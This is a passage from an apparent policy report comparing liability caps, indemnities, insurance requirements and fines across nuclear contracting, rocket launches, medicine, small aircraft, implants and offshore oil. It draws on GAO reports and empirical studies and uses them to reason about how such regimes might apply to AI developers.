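The department does not buy insurance for nuclear accidents or require contractors to hold it. American Nuclear Insurers has routinely declined to provide it, citing contamination and past litigation at the sites. In 1998 it estimated that any policy would pay at most $200 million and cost between $500,000 and $2 million a year. Insuring 60 main contractors would therefore have cost $30 million to $120 million a year and covered about 2 per cent of the indemnity. The department calculates that it has paid less in claims than it would have paid in premiums, though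 this comparison leaves out the inspections that an insurer might have carried out. The largest settlement it describes was $375 million, for landowners near the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado.

The department also argues that good contractors would refuse nuclear work without the indemnity. Brown (2021), writing for a group of contractors, likewise expects private suppliers would be extremely reluctant to work without it. The department's authority to grant new indemnities lapsed from August 1987 to August 1988, which partly tested this claim. The University of California signed new contracts for three laboratories with a weaker defence indemnity, and the operators of Brookhaven National Laboratory and the Nevada Test Site renewed theirs without Price-Anderson cover. General Electric refused a contract on the weaker terms. Some contractors would evidently accept less protection, at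 least while they expect Congress to restore the full indemnity.

### Fines as a substitute for recourse

In the care model, a complete indemnity without recourse has the same effect on the contractor as a liability cap of zero. The contractor may still fear losing its contract or its reputation, but the size of the public's losses no longer affects what it pays.

Some members of Congress tried to change this in the mid-1980s, when the department's ageing sites drew criticism for safety and environmental failures. They proposed that the government recover its payments from contractors that had been grossly negligent, and some wanted to include ordinary negligence. Contractors objected that courts could not reliably tell degrees of negligence apart and that lawsuits would multiply. In March 1988 the Senate voted 53 to 41 to set aside the recovery proposal, but it approved fines by 94 to 0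 as a compromise. The law that followed allowed fines of up to $100,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately.

With a right of recourse, the government could have recovered more from a contractor after a worse accident. A fine can punish a dangerous practice before anyone is hurt, but only if a rule forbids the practice. GAO's *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999) found that the Department of Energy had issued enforceable rules in only two of 11 planned areas, radiation protection for workers and quality assurance. Failures in training or maintenance could breach a contract without leading to a fine. The enforcement office had four investigators for nuclear facilities at 34 sites and relied largely on contractors to report their own violations.

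The office took its first enforcement actions in 1996 and had taken 33 by the end of 1998. It imposed more than $1.8 million in fines, about $605,000 of which exempt contractors did not have to pay.

| Contractor and site | Failure | Fine | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock & Wilcox, Mound | Exposed workers to excessive radiation during filter changes | $165,000 | Yes |
| University of California, Livermore | Exposed workers to radiation above the limits at a shredder | $159,375 | No |
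| University of California, Livermore | Repeatedly broke procedures for preventing uncontrolled nuclear reactions | $153,750 | No |
| Associated Universities, Brookhaven | Trained radiation technicians inadequately and exposed staff | $142,500 | No |
| Fluor Daniel, Hanford | Broke safety procedures at plutonium facilities, one of which had an explosion | $140,625 | Yes |

Even the fines that contractors paid were small. Fluor Daniel's fine came to about 0.3 per cent of the $45.8 million fee it could earn at Hanford in 1999.

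### The nonprofit exemption

The 1988 law exempted seven named contractors from fines for violations at nine laboratories. They were the University of California, the University of Chicago, Princeton University, two university consortia, the research institute Battelle and the telephone company AT&T, which ran Sandia National Laboratories. The exemption also covered their subcontractors and suppliers, including for-profit companies. In 1993 the department extended it to all nonprofit educational institutions. Firms in European AI test programmes can also avoid fines, but they remain liable for damages, whereas the exempt laboratory contractors were protected from both.

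The main argument for the exemption was that these contractors were paid only their costs, so a university would have had to pay a fine from its own funds. Congress feared that it might give up the laboratory instead. The Department of Energy's *Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act*, published in 1999, recommended extending the exemption to every nonprofit contractor while continuing to fine companies. It argued that contract terms could hold nonprofits to account and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treated them similarly.

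GAO found little support for these arguments. By 1999 every major laboratory contractor except Stanford University could earn a fee on top of its costs, and the department could reduce a fine if a contractor could not pay it. Brookhaven Science Associates, a nonprofit, also took over Brookhaven without an exemption. This weakens the claim that nonprofits would refuse to work under the threat of fines, though it is only one case. The NRC fined nonprofits too, though less than companies. In 1985 it collected a $2,000 fine from Princeton, which the department's rules would have exempted.

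The contracts did little to punish poor safety. In the 1998 financial year, the University of California received 96 per cent of the $6.4 million fee available for Livermore, despite the two violations in the table. The following year, it could lose at most $252,000 of that fee for unsatisfactory health and safety performance. At Brookhaven, radioactive tritium leaked into an aquifer that supplied drinking water, but the department had consistently rated the contractor's safety performance as good or excellent. The department eventually ended the contract.

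GAO recommended that the department drop the exemption it had created, and suggested that Congress consider ending the whole exemption. The department answered that Congress should decide. In 2001, GAO supported a repeal bill because virtually all nonprofit contractors could by then earn a fee.

That bill raised the question of how much of a contractor's fee should be subject to fines. GAO's *Civil Penalties for Nuclear Safety Violations* warned against limiting fines to the performance-based part of the fee, because two contractors received only a fixed fee and would have remained exempt, and others could have renegotiated their contracts to move money into the fixed part.

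The Energy Policy Act of 2005 ended the exemption and avoided that loophole by counting all fees. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, a nonprofit's fines cannot exceed the total fees it receives in one year under the relevant contract. For-profit contractors have no such ceiling. The change did not apply to violations under contracts signed before 8 August 2005, so the old exemption could continue until those contracts ended.

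The ceiling's effect varies between laboratories. Based on its 1999 fee, the University of California could have paid up to $6.4 million for violations at Livermore, about 20 times what the department assessed there in 1998. Princeton's fee for its plasma laboratory was $10,000, less than a tenth of the maximum daily fine for a single violation. A contractor that takes no fee, as Stanford did then, would have a ceiling of zero, so it would in effect still be exempt.

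### Did the exemption affect safety?

The enforcement figures can't show whether exempt contractors were less careful. Between 1996 and 1998 the department placed two cases in its most serious category, which is too few for a comparison. One involved EG&G, a company that had to pay its fines, and the other involved the University of California, which did not. The sites also did different work, and a contractor that reported its problems could appear less safe than one that concealed them.

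GAO based its favourable view of the fines on how the programme worked, including its independence from the offices that managed the contracts and its checks that contractors had corrected their mistakes. GAO did not show that accidents or radiation doses had fallen. The exemption also removed only part of the penalty, because the department still published exempt contractors' violations and required corrections. Any harm to safety from waiving the fines may therefore have been modest.

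A comparison of safety before and after 2005 would also be hard to interpret, because in March 1999 the department had begun moving towards contracts that put the whole fee at risk for poor safety. A later improvement might have come from either change. The case for ending the exemption therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

### Defence work and anti-terrorism technology

The weaker indemnity that the University of California accepted in 1987 came from Public Law 85-804, which allows certain agencies to cover contractors for unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. The work must help national defence, and a senior official must approve the indemnity for a specific project. An AI developer could seek this indemnity for defence work, but it would have to persuade the agency that its model posed an unusually hazardous risk.

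This indemnity is optional and gives victims less help than Price-Anderson does. They must sue under ordinary state law, and the contractor keeps its legal defences. Under the standard contract clause, the government pays only for losses that insurance does not cover. The contractor pays the insurance deductible, so it has a small financial stake in each accident.

The Department of Energy says the cover excludes gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but the exclusion in the contract clause it quotes is narrower. If a contractor's principal officials act with wilful misconduct or a lack of good faith, the contractor loses cover for the government's claims against it and for damage to its own property. Claims by injured outsiders appear to remain covered, so the exclusion may do little to make a contractor protect the public.

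The SAFETY Act of 2002 uses a liability cap instead of a government indemnity. It lets the Department of Homeland Security approve products and services, including software, that help prevent or respond to terrorism. The seller must carry the amount of liability insurance that the department sets. If an act of terrorism leads to claims over the technology, the seller cannot owe more than that amount, and victims bear any loss above it. The department may not require more insurance than the seller can reasonably obtain without distorting the product's price.

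A seller can apply for a further certification that gives it a presumptive defence against these lawsuits. A victim can overcome the defence by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when it submitted information to the department, but proving that the seller made the product carelessly is not enough. Without this certification, the seller's main financial reason to take care is that its insurance premium reflects its safety practices. Certification weakens that incentive because insurers expect to pay fewer claims and have less reason to check those practices.

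### How large would a fine have to be?

If the government fully indemnified the AI developer in the earlier worked example, the developer would gain nothing from spending $80 million or $400 million a year on care, because the government would pay for the accident.

The government could make the developer bear the first part of any loss. That could lead a developer with $20 billion in assets to spend $80 million, but not $400 million.

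A fine could get the developer to spend the full $400 million on precautions because a regulator can impose it without waiting for an accident. If an inspector had a one-in-four chance each year of discovering that the developer had skipped the precautions, a fine of just over $1.6 billion would make them worthwhile, and the developer could afford to pay it. However, the regulator would have to know which precautions to require, which is harder for AI than for established radiation hazards.

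The department's fines would be far too small for this purpose. At the 1999 maximum of $110,000 a day, a violation lasting a year would cost about $40 million, half the price of the cheaper precaution, even if inspectors were certain to discover it.

The government must also make sure that the contractor pays the fine out of its own money. In the 1990s the University of California paid the state of California more than $88,000 over hazardous waste violations at two laboratories, and the Energy Department reimbursed the university.

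## Rocket launches: insurance, government cover and waivers between firms

Rocket companies normally get government help only after a large loss, whereas the Energy Department covers its nuclear contractors from the first dollar of damage to the public. Before a launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates how much harm an accident could plausibly do, and the company must insure itself for that amount. The government may pay claims above that amount up to a ceiling, and the company owes anything beyond the ceiling.

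Congress created this scheme in 1988 by amending the Commercial Space Launch Act, to help American companies compete abroad and to protect everyone involved in a launch from catastrophic losses. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) cites studies showing that China, France and Russia went further and put no limit on government cover.

### How the FAA calculates the loss

The amount of insurance depends on the launch's maximum probable loss, the greatest loss that the FAA can reasonably expect. Under *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a loss to the public counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million. In symbols, the maximum probable loss is the largest amount ℓ for which

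P(loss ≥ ℓ) ≥ 1/10,000,000

The FAA uses software to simulate many possible accidents, based on the rocket's path, the ways it could fail, the probability of each failure and the debris that would fall. The software estimates how many people each accident would kill or seriously injure, and the FAA values each casualty at $3 million. According to the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), a report by a committee drawn largely from industry, casualties rather than property damage determine about 80 per cent of the insurance requirements for flights.

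Suppose the simulations for a launch gave these invented results:

| Loss to the public | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|
| $30m | 1 in 1 million |
| $100m | 1 in 10 million |
| $400m | 1 in 100 million |

The maximum probable loss is $100 million, so the launch company buys $100 million of insurance. A $400 million accident is possible, but the FAA considers it too unlikely to require insurance.

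The law requires at most $500 million of this insurance, or less if the world market doesn't offer that much at a reasonable cost. The company may also need up to $100 million of separate cover for government property. Instead of buying a policy, the company can show that it has the money itself.

In 2012 launch companies were required to carry an average of $99 million in insurance for harm to the public. Premiums were about 1 per cent of the cover, or roughly $1 million a launch. A company could lower its requirement by flying over fewer people, but halving a $100 million requirement would save only about $500,000 in premiums. The FAA's safety rules probably do more to protect the public, because they limit the risk to any individual to one in a million and a company cannot launch without a licence.

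### Who pays above the insurance

Government cover starts where the required insurance ends. *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* in the U.S. Code limits it to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) estimated that limit at $3.1 billion in 2017. If prices have risen by about a third since then, the limit is now around $4 billion.

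Congress must still provide the money. If a court decision indicates that claims may exceed the insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The statute limits the plan for one accident to $1.5 billion and does not mention inflation, so it is somewhat unclear how Congress would approve the full amount. If Congress refuses to pay, victims keep their claims against the company.

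The company has no cap on its own liability, so it also owes any damages above the government's ceiling. One clause in the regulations refers to the company having no liability above that ceiling, but the clause concerns losses to the government and does not take away the public's claims.

For the third test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket, in March 2024, the FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024) required $48 million of liability insurance for work on the ground before the flight and $500 million for the flight itself. The $48 million equals 16 casualties at $3 million each, although the licence does not show the calculation. The $500 million is the legal maximum, so the FAA's estimate of the loss may have been higher. Zafar, in *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval On Condition Of $500 Million*, reports the same requirement for a later flight.

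Using GAO's 2017 figure for the government layer, an accident during the third flight would have led to these payments:

| Public claims | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500m | SpaceX's insurers |
| Next $3.1bn | The government, if Congress provides the money |
| Anything above $3.6bn | SpaceX |

If the accident had caused $5 billion of harm, the insurers would have paid $500 million, the government up to $3.1 billion and SpaceX at least $1.4 billion. If Congress had refused to pay, SpaceX would have owed $4.5 billion. Unlike reactor owners, launch companies don't share the cost of one another's accidents.

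The government can also pay from the first dollar in some cases. For an orbital launch, the compulsory insurance may end 30 days after payload release or ignition, whichever is later. The government layer replaces the insurance for claims from accidents after that. It can also cover risks that insurers usually exclude because cover isn't available at a reasonable price.

Under the U.S. Code, the government layer applies only to licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028. Congress has moved this deadline nine times since 1999. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that the latest extension came in a defence bill. Reactor owners, by comparison, can bring new plants into their scheme until 2065.

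### Has the government ever paid?

By 2012 no claim from the public had exceeded a launch company's insurance, so the government had never had to pay. The 2024 committee reported that about 1,000 American launches since 1986 had injured no uninvolved member of the public. Some rockets had failed, but claims had reached only a small fraction of the required insurance.

This is a good safety record, but it cannot confirm probabilities as low as one in ten million. Even if each launch had a one in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, 1,000 launches would still have a 37 per cent chance of causing no injuries. The record also does not show whether Congress would pay promptly after a disaster.

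### Waivers between the firms

A launch involves many firms whose property could be lost in the same accident. The law requires the launch company, its customers, and their contractors and subcontractors to sign cross-waivers, in which each agrees to bear its own property losses, whoever was at fault. Each also promises to cover the others against claims for injuries to its own employees. The government joins the waivers, but it waives claims for damage to its own property only above the required insurance.

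The waivers also cover firms that make individual components. If a faulty valve destroys a rocket carrying a $200 million satellite, the satellite's owner cannot sue the valve maker or the launch company and must rely on its own property insurance. The firms avoid suing one another, and they don't each have to buy liability cover for the same satellite. But the valve maker has less financial reason to prevent the failure, as suppliers do in the nuclear scheme.

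Each firm must pass the waiver on to its own contractors. If the launch company forgets to include the waiver in a contract and the contractor then sues the satellite's owner, the launch company must cover the claim.

People outside the launch keep their right to claim because they never agreed to the risk and received nothing in return for bearing it. The regulations define a third party as anyone other than the firms involved, their contractors, the crew, passengers and government astronauts. Other government staff who work on the launch also count as third parties, so they can claim for their injuries.

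A victim must still prove that someone is legally liable, and the launch company keeps the defences that a reactor owner must give up after a severe release. But the victim can sue any responsible firm, and the launch company's policy covers all of them. The insurer generally cannot recover its payment from a supplier, such as a valve maker, even if the supplier's part caused the accident. This gives suppliers much the same protection as channelling does in the nuclear scheme.

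Firms that build and sell AI products could sign similar waivers, and AI customer contracts already limit some claims between businesses. Weil and Arnold would draw the same line between firms and outsiders as the launch rules do. Getting everyone to sign would be harder for AI, because a launch company knows its contractors and customers before ignition, whereas strangers can download an AI model's weights and fine-tune them years after release.

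### What removes the protection

The government will not pay for harm that results from wilful misconduct by the firm seeking payment. The cross-waivers do not apply to such harm either, so a satellite owner might be able to sue a launch company that knowingly ignored a dangerous fault. Negligence does not remove either protection, and the rules do not treat gross negligence differently.

Unlike the Energy Department's nuclear indemnity, this gives firms a reason to avoid the worst conduct. But it may leave victims with less money. If a launch company's wilful misconduct caused $5 billion of harm, victims would have to rely on the insurance and the company's assets.

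A company that breaks its licence conditions can lose the licence and be fined up to $100,000 for each day of the violation.

### Official doubts about the calculation

In 2012 GAO found that the FAA had used the same method since 1988. Insurance officials and risk modellers called it outdated. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) reported that the FAA had probably overestimated the number of casualties in an accident and underestimated the cost of each one.

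The FAA corrected its casualty estimates in 2016, which tended to reduce insurance requirements. It kept the value of $3 million per casualty, although a research institute it had consulted recommended $5 million to $6 million. Correcting the estimates but not the value moved some of the risk from insurers to the government. Doubling the value to $6 million would nearly double the typical requirement, because casualties account for most of the loss. The 2024 committee opposed any increase, arguing that it would make insurance too expensive.

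The FAA chose the one-in-ten-million threshold so that launch companies would have to buy some insurance, and did not derive it from insurance data. In 1996 it reasoned that a launch from a federal site had at most about a one in a million chance of injuring the public. A threshold of one in a million would therefore have produced a maximum probable loss of zero, and companies would have needed no insurance.

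The FAA committee recommended changing the threshold to one in a million, arguing that companies now have to insure against losses that nobody reasonably expects. In the invented example above, this would reduce the required insurance from $100 million to $30 million. Launch companies would save on premiums, and the government would take on more of the risk.

This choice matters more as launches increase. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the United States carried out 217 commercial launches in 2025 and that the government expects 10,000 licensed launches and reentries by 2035. If the 10,000 is a yearly total and each flight has a one in ten million chance of exceeding its insurance, the government faces about a one in 1,000 chance of a claim each year. Under the committee's threshold, the chance could be one in 100. It could be higher for rockets such as Starship, whose insurance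 is capped at $500 million even if the maximum probable loss is greater.

GAO recommended in 2018 that the FAA re-examine the threshold and estimate how its new method affected premiums and the government's liability. GAO's record, updated to May 2026, still lists both as open. Congress has therefore extended the government layer without a current official estimate of what its risk-sharing rules cost.

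### Could a regulator calculate this for an AI model?

A launch suits this calculation because it is a single event with clear limits. The company chooses the path in advance, the FAA can find out how many people live below it, and engineers can estimate where debris of a given size would land. Earlier failures provide some evidence of how often rockets break up.

For an AI model, a regulator would need to list the ways in which a release could cause harm and estimate

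P(loss ≥ ℓ) ≈ Σ qᵢ × P(loss ≥ ℓ | i)

Here qᵢ is the chance of event i, such as criminals using the model to shut down a power grid, and the second term is the chance that the event causes at least ℓ of harm. The sum is a good approximation when each event is rare.

To estimate qᵢ for the power grid, the regulator would have to know how many people might attempt the attack, how often the model's safeguards would fail, and how much the model would improve the attackers' chances compared with other tools. The size of the loss would depend on how many people lost power and for how long. People can keep using a model for years, so the regulator would also have to choose a period to cover. It would also have to allow for the same flaw causing harm in many places at once.

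Records of past use could help with common and fairly small losses, such as unauthorised purchases by AI agents, but they provide little information about rare catastrophes. Tests have a similar limit, because a fault that occurs once in a million requests could easily go undetected in a million tests and then occur about 1,000 times in a billion requests.

It is unclear whether anyone has calculated a maximum probable loss for the release of an AI model. Trout's $200 billion figure is only illustrative.

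Even a reliable calculation could produce a figure too large to insure. In the earlier example, a developer that spends $400 million a year on care still has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Under the FAA's threshold, its maximum probable loss for one year would be at least $100 billion. If the launch scheme's limits applied, insurance would pay $500 million and the government up to $3.1 billion, using the 2017 figure. The developer would owe the remaining $96.4 billion but has only $20 billion in assets, so victims would have at least $76.4 billion of uncompensated losses.

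## Medicine, small aircraft and oil: what changed when liability was limited

The nuclear and launch schemes' effects on safety are hard to measure, because each scheme covered a whole American industry at once and serious accidents were rare. Medical injuries and small-plane crashes are much more common, and some laws limited liability for them only in certain states or only for certain planes. Researchers can therefore compare the group a law covered with the group it didn't, before and after the change. If injuries rise by 12 per cent where liability has fallen and by 2 per cent elsewhere, they attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, is reliable only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

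### Caps on malpractice damages

Many American states cap noneconomic damages, the compensation for pain and suffering, in lawsuits against doctors and hospitals. Patients can still recover their medical costs and lost earnings. Suppose a surgeon's mistake costs a patient $300,000 in treatment and lost earnings, and a jury adds $1 million for pain and suffering. If the state caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, the patient receives $550,000 instead of $1.3 million.

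The strongest evidence that these caps reduce care comes from *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). The study compared hospitals in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, with hospitals in 26 states that did not. It measured harm with Patient Safety Indicators, which use hospital billing records to count injuries that good care could have prevented. Preventable injuries rose by 10 to 15 per cent after the caps, according to Engstrom's 2015 Jotwell review of an earlier version of the study. The increase was gradual and fairly consistent across the five states, but deaths did not rise. In a 2022 report on California's cap, the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research cited a 16 per cent increase in injuries as the best available estimate.

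Billing records miss many injuries, and Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in the five states could explain the increase. Better reporting could also explain part of it. Engstrom notes that many experts think fear of lawsuits makes doctors hide their mistakes. If they are right, a cap could raise the number of recorded injuries without making care worse.

Engstrom found the result surprising because malpractice law rarely costs a careless doctor much. Only about 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims brings no payment. When a claim does succeed, an insurer usually pays, and the doctor's premium rarely depends on his or her own record. A lower cap therefore gives the doctor little reason to behave differently, as in the earlier example of a developer with a flat premium, but a hospital that bears some of its own losses has more reason to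 respond.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Most other research has not found that caps make care worse. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found no evidence that hospital quality declined after states capped damages. Their working paper version, which used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008, concluded that liability plays "at most a modest role" in improving care. But they also found signs that care improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards. The standard of care that courts require may therefore affect quality more than the size of the damages they award.

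*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of the link between the risk of a lawsuit and the quality of care. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

| Outcome | Studies | No association | Some evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
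| Other measures, including Patient Safety Indicators | 12 | 7 | 5 |

A count like this can mislead because a study that finds no effect may be imprecise. If a study estimates that a cap had no effect on injuries, with a margin of error of 15 percentage points either way, the result is consistent with both no effect and the increase that Zabinski and Black found. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, argues that the review may have hidden a real effect by combining studies of legal changes, some of them minor, with studies of insurance premiums and past claims. It adds that doctors often misunderstand the law and do not respond to actual differences in their exposure.

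*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 pieces of evidence and gives more weight to studies that follow states over time. It concludes that caps on noneconomic damages reduce medical spending and attract doctors without generally harming patients. If doctors provide fewer services and patients do no worse, some of those services were probably defensive medicine, care that doctors provide mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members stand to gain from caps, funded the review, which has not yet been peer reviewed. Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that null results are hard to interpret and warn that few studies correct for a recently discovered bias, which can arise when states adopt a reform at different times and its effects differ.

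Doctors who treat active-duty soldiers on American military bases are immune from malpractice suits, which is much stronger protection than a cap. According to the review, Frakes and Gruber found in 2019 that this immunity reduced the number of diagnostic procedures. The result shows that doctors respond to liability, but not whether patients are better off, because a drop in testing could mean less waste or less care.

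The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zabinski and Black found no increase in deaths, and most of the studies that Mello and colleagues reviewed didn't either. They disagree mainly about less serious injuries, which fewer studies have measured. The evidence is therefore consistent with a moderate increase in preventable injuries after a cap but does not establish one.

### The 1994 law on older aircraft

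Lawsuits against the makers of small planes multiplied from the 1970s. American courts had been moving from negligence towards strict liability. Drews's *Strict producer liability and safety in the general aviation industry* traces this change to an influential 1965 legal text. Manufacturers faced claims over every plane they had ever built, including some from the 1930s. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes because of the lawsuits.

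The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. It is a liability shield rather than a cap. About two-thirds of the fleet was already past the age limit when the law took effect. AVweb's *GARA* lists exceptions for people who were not aboard, patients on medical flights, and manufacturers that knowingly misled the FAA.

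Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the law to study how owners and pilots respond to a change in liability. Manufacturers normally respond too, which makes it hard to separate the two effects on safety. Here, though, the manufacturer had designed and sold the plane at least 18 years earlier and could do little to alter it. Any sudden change in accidents when planes reached 18 years would therefore be due mostly to owners and pilots.

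The study followed 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003, which gave 367,176 yearly observations. Half of the planes had been in an accident, so the study reweighted the sample to match the whole fleet. It compared planes over and under 18 years old before and after 1994, adjusting for each plane's age, model and use. The yearly chance of an accident was about 0.74 per cent, and it fell by about 11 per cent when the manufacturer's liability ended. Given the standard error, the fall could be anywhere from about 1 per cent to slightly over 20 per cent. On the blog Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok gives a figure of 13.6 per cent from the version published in 2012.

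Several checks support the result. In data from after 1994 alone, accidents fell by about 12 per cent as planes turned 18. A placebo test that treated 1987 as the year the law passed showed no fall. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 suggested a 15 per cent reduction, but it was not statistically significant.

People also flew these planes less, and less dangerously. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5 per cent and night flying dropped sharply, although the data on flying habits covered only two years after the law. The evidence on precautions comes from accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, since careful and careless pilots should be about equally likely to have one. In that group, pilots of exempted planes were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and their planes were about 14.5 per cent more likely to have been inspected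 in the previous year.

The effect on deaths is much less certain. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that the law would have prevented about 150 accidents and 58 deaths in a year like 1993, assuming that deaths fell in the same proportion as accidents. But when they separated accidents by severity, only minor ones had become less frequent, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. They put little weight on the breakdown because each type of accident was so rare.

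The study does not show that manufacturers build equally safe planes when they face less liability. A new plane still exposes its maker to lawsuits for 18 years, so the law preserved most of the incentive to design it well. The law removed only damages due 18 or more years later, and at an interest rate of 5 per cent, a dollar due in 18 years costs the manufacturer about 42 cents today. A cap on claims over new planes could have had a very different effect.

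The law helped the industry. Cessna and Beech returned to making small planes, and by 1997 Cessna was facing fewer than half as many new lawsuits as in the five years before the law. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the change, apparently because they valued a supply of new planes more than their members' right to sue over old ones. AVweb says the law left owners, pilots, mechanics and the makers of newer parts more exposed to lawsuits, but Helland and Tabarrok think injured people could rarely recover their losses from anyone but the manufacturer.

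### Why suppliers of implant materials left

Manufacturers left the small-plane market to escape claims over their own products, whereas chemical companies left the medical implant market because of claims over other firms' products. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied how the chemical companies' departure affected the development of new implants.

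In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. Many of the implants broke apart in patients' bodies, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant and earned only a few thousand dollars from the business. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

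Other suppliers faced similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In a survey from the mid-1990s, about 60 per cent of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

Galasso and Luo explain the departures with a simple model. Suppose that the most any implant maker would pay for a unit of material is 1, and that customers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each sale exposes the supplier to an expected liability cost of l, which includes legal fees. If making the material costs nothing, the supplier chooses the price p that maximises

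(p − l) × (1 − p)

The best price is (1 + l)/2, which gives a profit of (1 − l)²/4. Without liability, the price is 0.5 and half the customers buy. If l is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter of them buy. Once l reaches 1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves the market. DuPont could leave easily because implants accounted for a tiny share of polymer sales.

The study compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excluded jaw and breast implants, where safety failures might have discouraged inventors directly. The sample contained 46,645 patents in 2,696 narrow categories. After 1990 each implant category had about 0.56 fewer patents a year than expected, a 36 per cent fall, significant at the 1 per cent level. Patents for the polymers themselves did not decline.

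The loss of suppliers is a convincing explanation for much of the decline in invention, although the study cannot rule out every other cause. Patients' fears and the implant makers' own legal risks would probably have affected American and foreign firms similarly, since both sold in the American market. But the decline was larger among American firms than among foreign ones, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. Hospital data also showed no significant drop in implant procedures, which suggests that patients' fears did not greatly reduce demand.

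### Did protection bring the suppliers back?

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets a supplier of raw materials or components for medical implants have a lawsuit dismissed early if its product was not itself dangerous or defective and it took no part in designing, testing or making the implant. By 2016 companies had used the law in five cases and won all of them.

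Implant patents returned to their earlier level relative to patents for other devices within four or five years. The evidence for this recovery is weaker than the evidence for the decline. The difference before and after the law was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering stronger indemnities. The study also measured inventions rather than sales of materials, so it is only indirect evidence that suppliers came back.

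DuPont's experience also shows that a liability cap can be the wrong protection for a supplier. A cap on damages would have saved DuPont nothing in the cases it won, because its costs came from defending itself. A right to early dismissal would have saved it most of those costs. An indemnity from Vitek would have become almost worthless when Vitek went bankrupt.

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the benefit of any injuries avoided. Some of those implants might have failed as Vitek's did. The study therefore supports protecting a supplier that cannot judge how others use its product, but it provides little evidence on how much care a supplier takes once protected.

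Liability does not always discourage invention. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo study lawsuits over medical devices and find fewer new products in the affected category but no fall in patenting by the firms involved. The lawsuits also appear to have led firms to develop safer devices. Galasso and Luo's 2019 paper describes two earlier studies, covering large American companies and medical devices, in which greater liability was associated with more research or more patents. Firms seem most likely to abandon a product because of liability when they earn little from it and cannot make it safer.

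### The oil-spill cap and Deepwater Horizon

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the company responsible for an offshore well pay the whole cost of cleaning up a spill. It originally capped the company's liability for other losses, such as fishermen's lost income, at $75 million, and the government has since raised that amount for inflation. The cap does not apply if the company caused the spill through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or by breaking a federal safety rule.

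In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge spill from BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP said it would pay legitimate claims above the cap, and it set up a $20 billion fund under pressure from the White House. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent, so the cap would not have protected it anyway. BP eventually put its total cost at about $65 billion, much of it for the clean-up and penalties, which the cap never covered.

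The disaster is a poor test of whether the cap made BP less careful. BP could not have known that it would lose the cap's protection, but it had good reason to doubt that a cap would still protect it after a disaster on this scale. It also had enough money to keep paying.

The $75 million cap matters most to operators rich enough to pay the full damages. Suppose a spill would cost $500 million to clean up and do $3 billion of other damage. An operator with $5 billion in assets would owe $575 million if it kept the cap and $3.5 billion if it lost it. A smaller operator with $300 million in assets would go bankrupt over the clean-up alone, so the cap would make no difference to its behaviour.

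Such a company has a strong reason to obey the safety rules, because a breach that causes a spill would cost it an extra $2.925 billion. It has less reason to do more than the rules require, so the exception makes the cap work like a safe harbour. This reasoning comes from the care model, and BP's case can't show whether it holds for smaller operators.

### Why the results differ

The four cases differ in several ways that affect how much care depends on liability.

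| Case | Who else can prevent harm | Who pays the damages | Safety regulator | Main victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice caps | Other medical staff | Mostly insurers, at premiums that rarely reflect a doctor's record | State licensing boards | Patients |
| Older small aircraft | Owners, pilots and mechanics | The manufacturer, until the plane turns 18 | FAA | People who chose to fly |
| Implant materials | Implant makers | The implant maker, or its supplier if it is bankrupt | Food and Drug Administration | Another firm's patients |
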